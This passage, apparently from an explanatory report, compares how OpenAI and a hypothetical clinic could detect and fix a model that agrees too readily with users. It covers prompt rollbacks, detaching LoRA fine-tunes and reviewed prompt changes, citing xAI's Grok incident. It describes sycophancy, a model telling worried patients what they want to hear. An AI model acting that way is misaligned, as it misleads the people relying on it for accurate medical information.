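The prompt change was at least a day faster, but it only reduced the problem, and OpenAI still had to replace the model. Noticing the fault took longer than either correction, even though ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users. A clinic that sends about 270 messages a day would receive far fewer complaints, so it might take weeks to notice that its model agrees too readily with worried patients.

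A clinic could restore an older model much faster than OpenAI did. OpenAI took 24 hours because it had to keep a very large service stable, but a clinic that stores its LoRA correction in a separate file could detach it in minutes. The clinic would also need to have kept a tested prompt for the original model. Repairing the fine-tuned model would take longer, because the clinic would have to find or write better examples, train again and have physicians review the new replies.

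Quick changes to a prompt are also risky, as xAI's unreviewed change to Grok's prompt showed a few weeks later. Dingler reports that xAI responded by publishing its prompts and requiring a review of every change. A clinic that required the same review would correct faults a little more slowly, but it could keep the last approved prompt ready to restore in an emergency.
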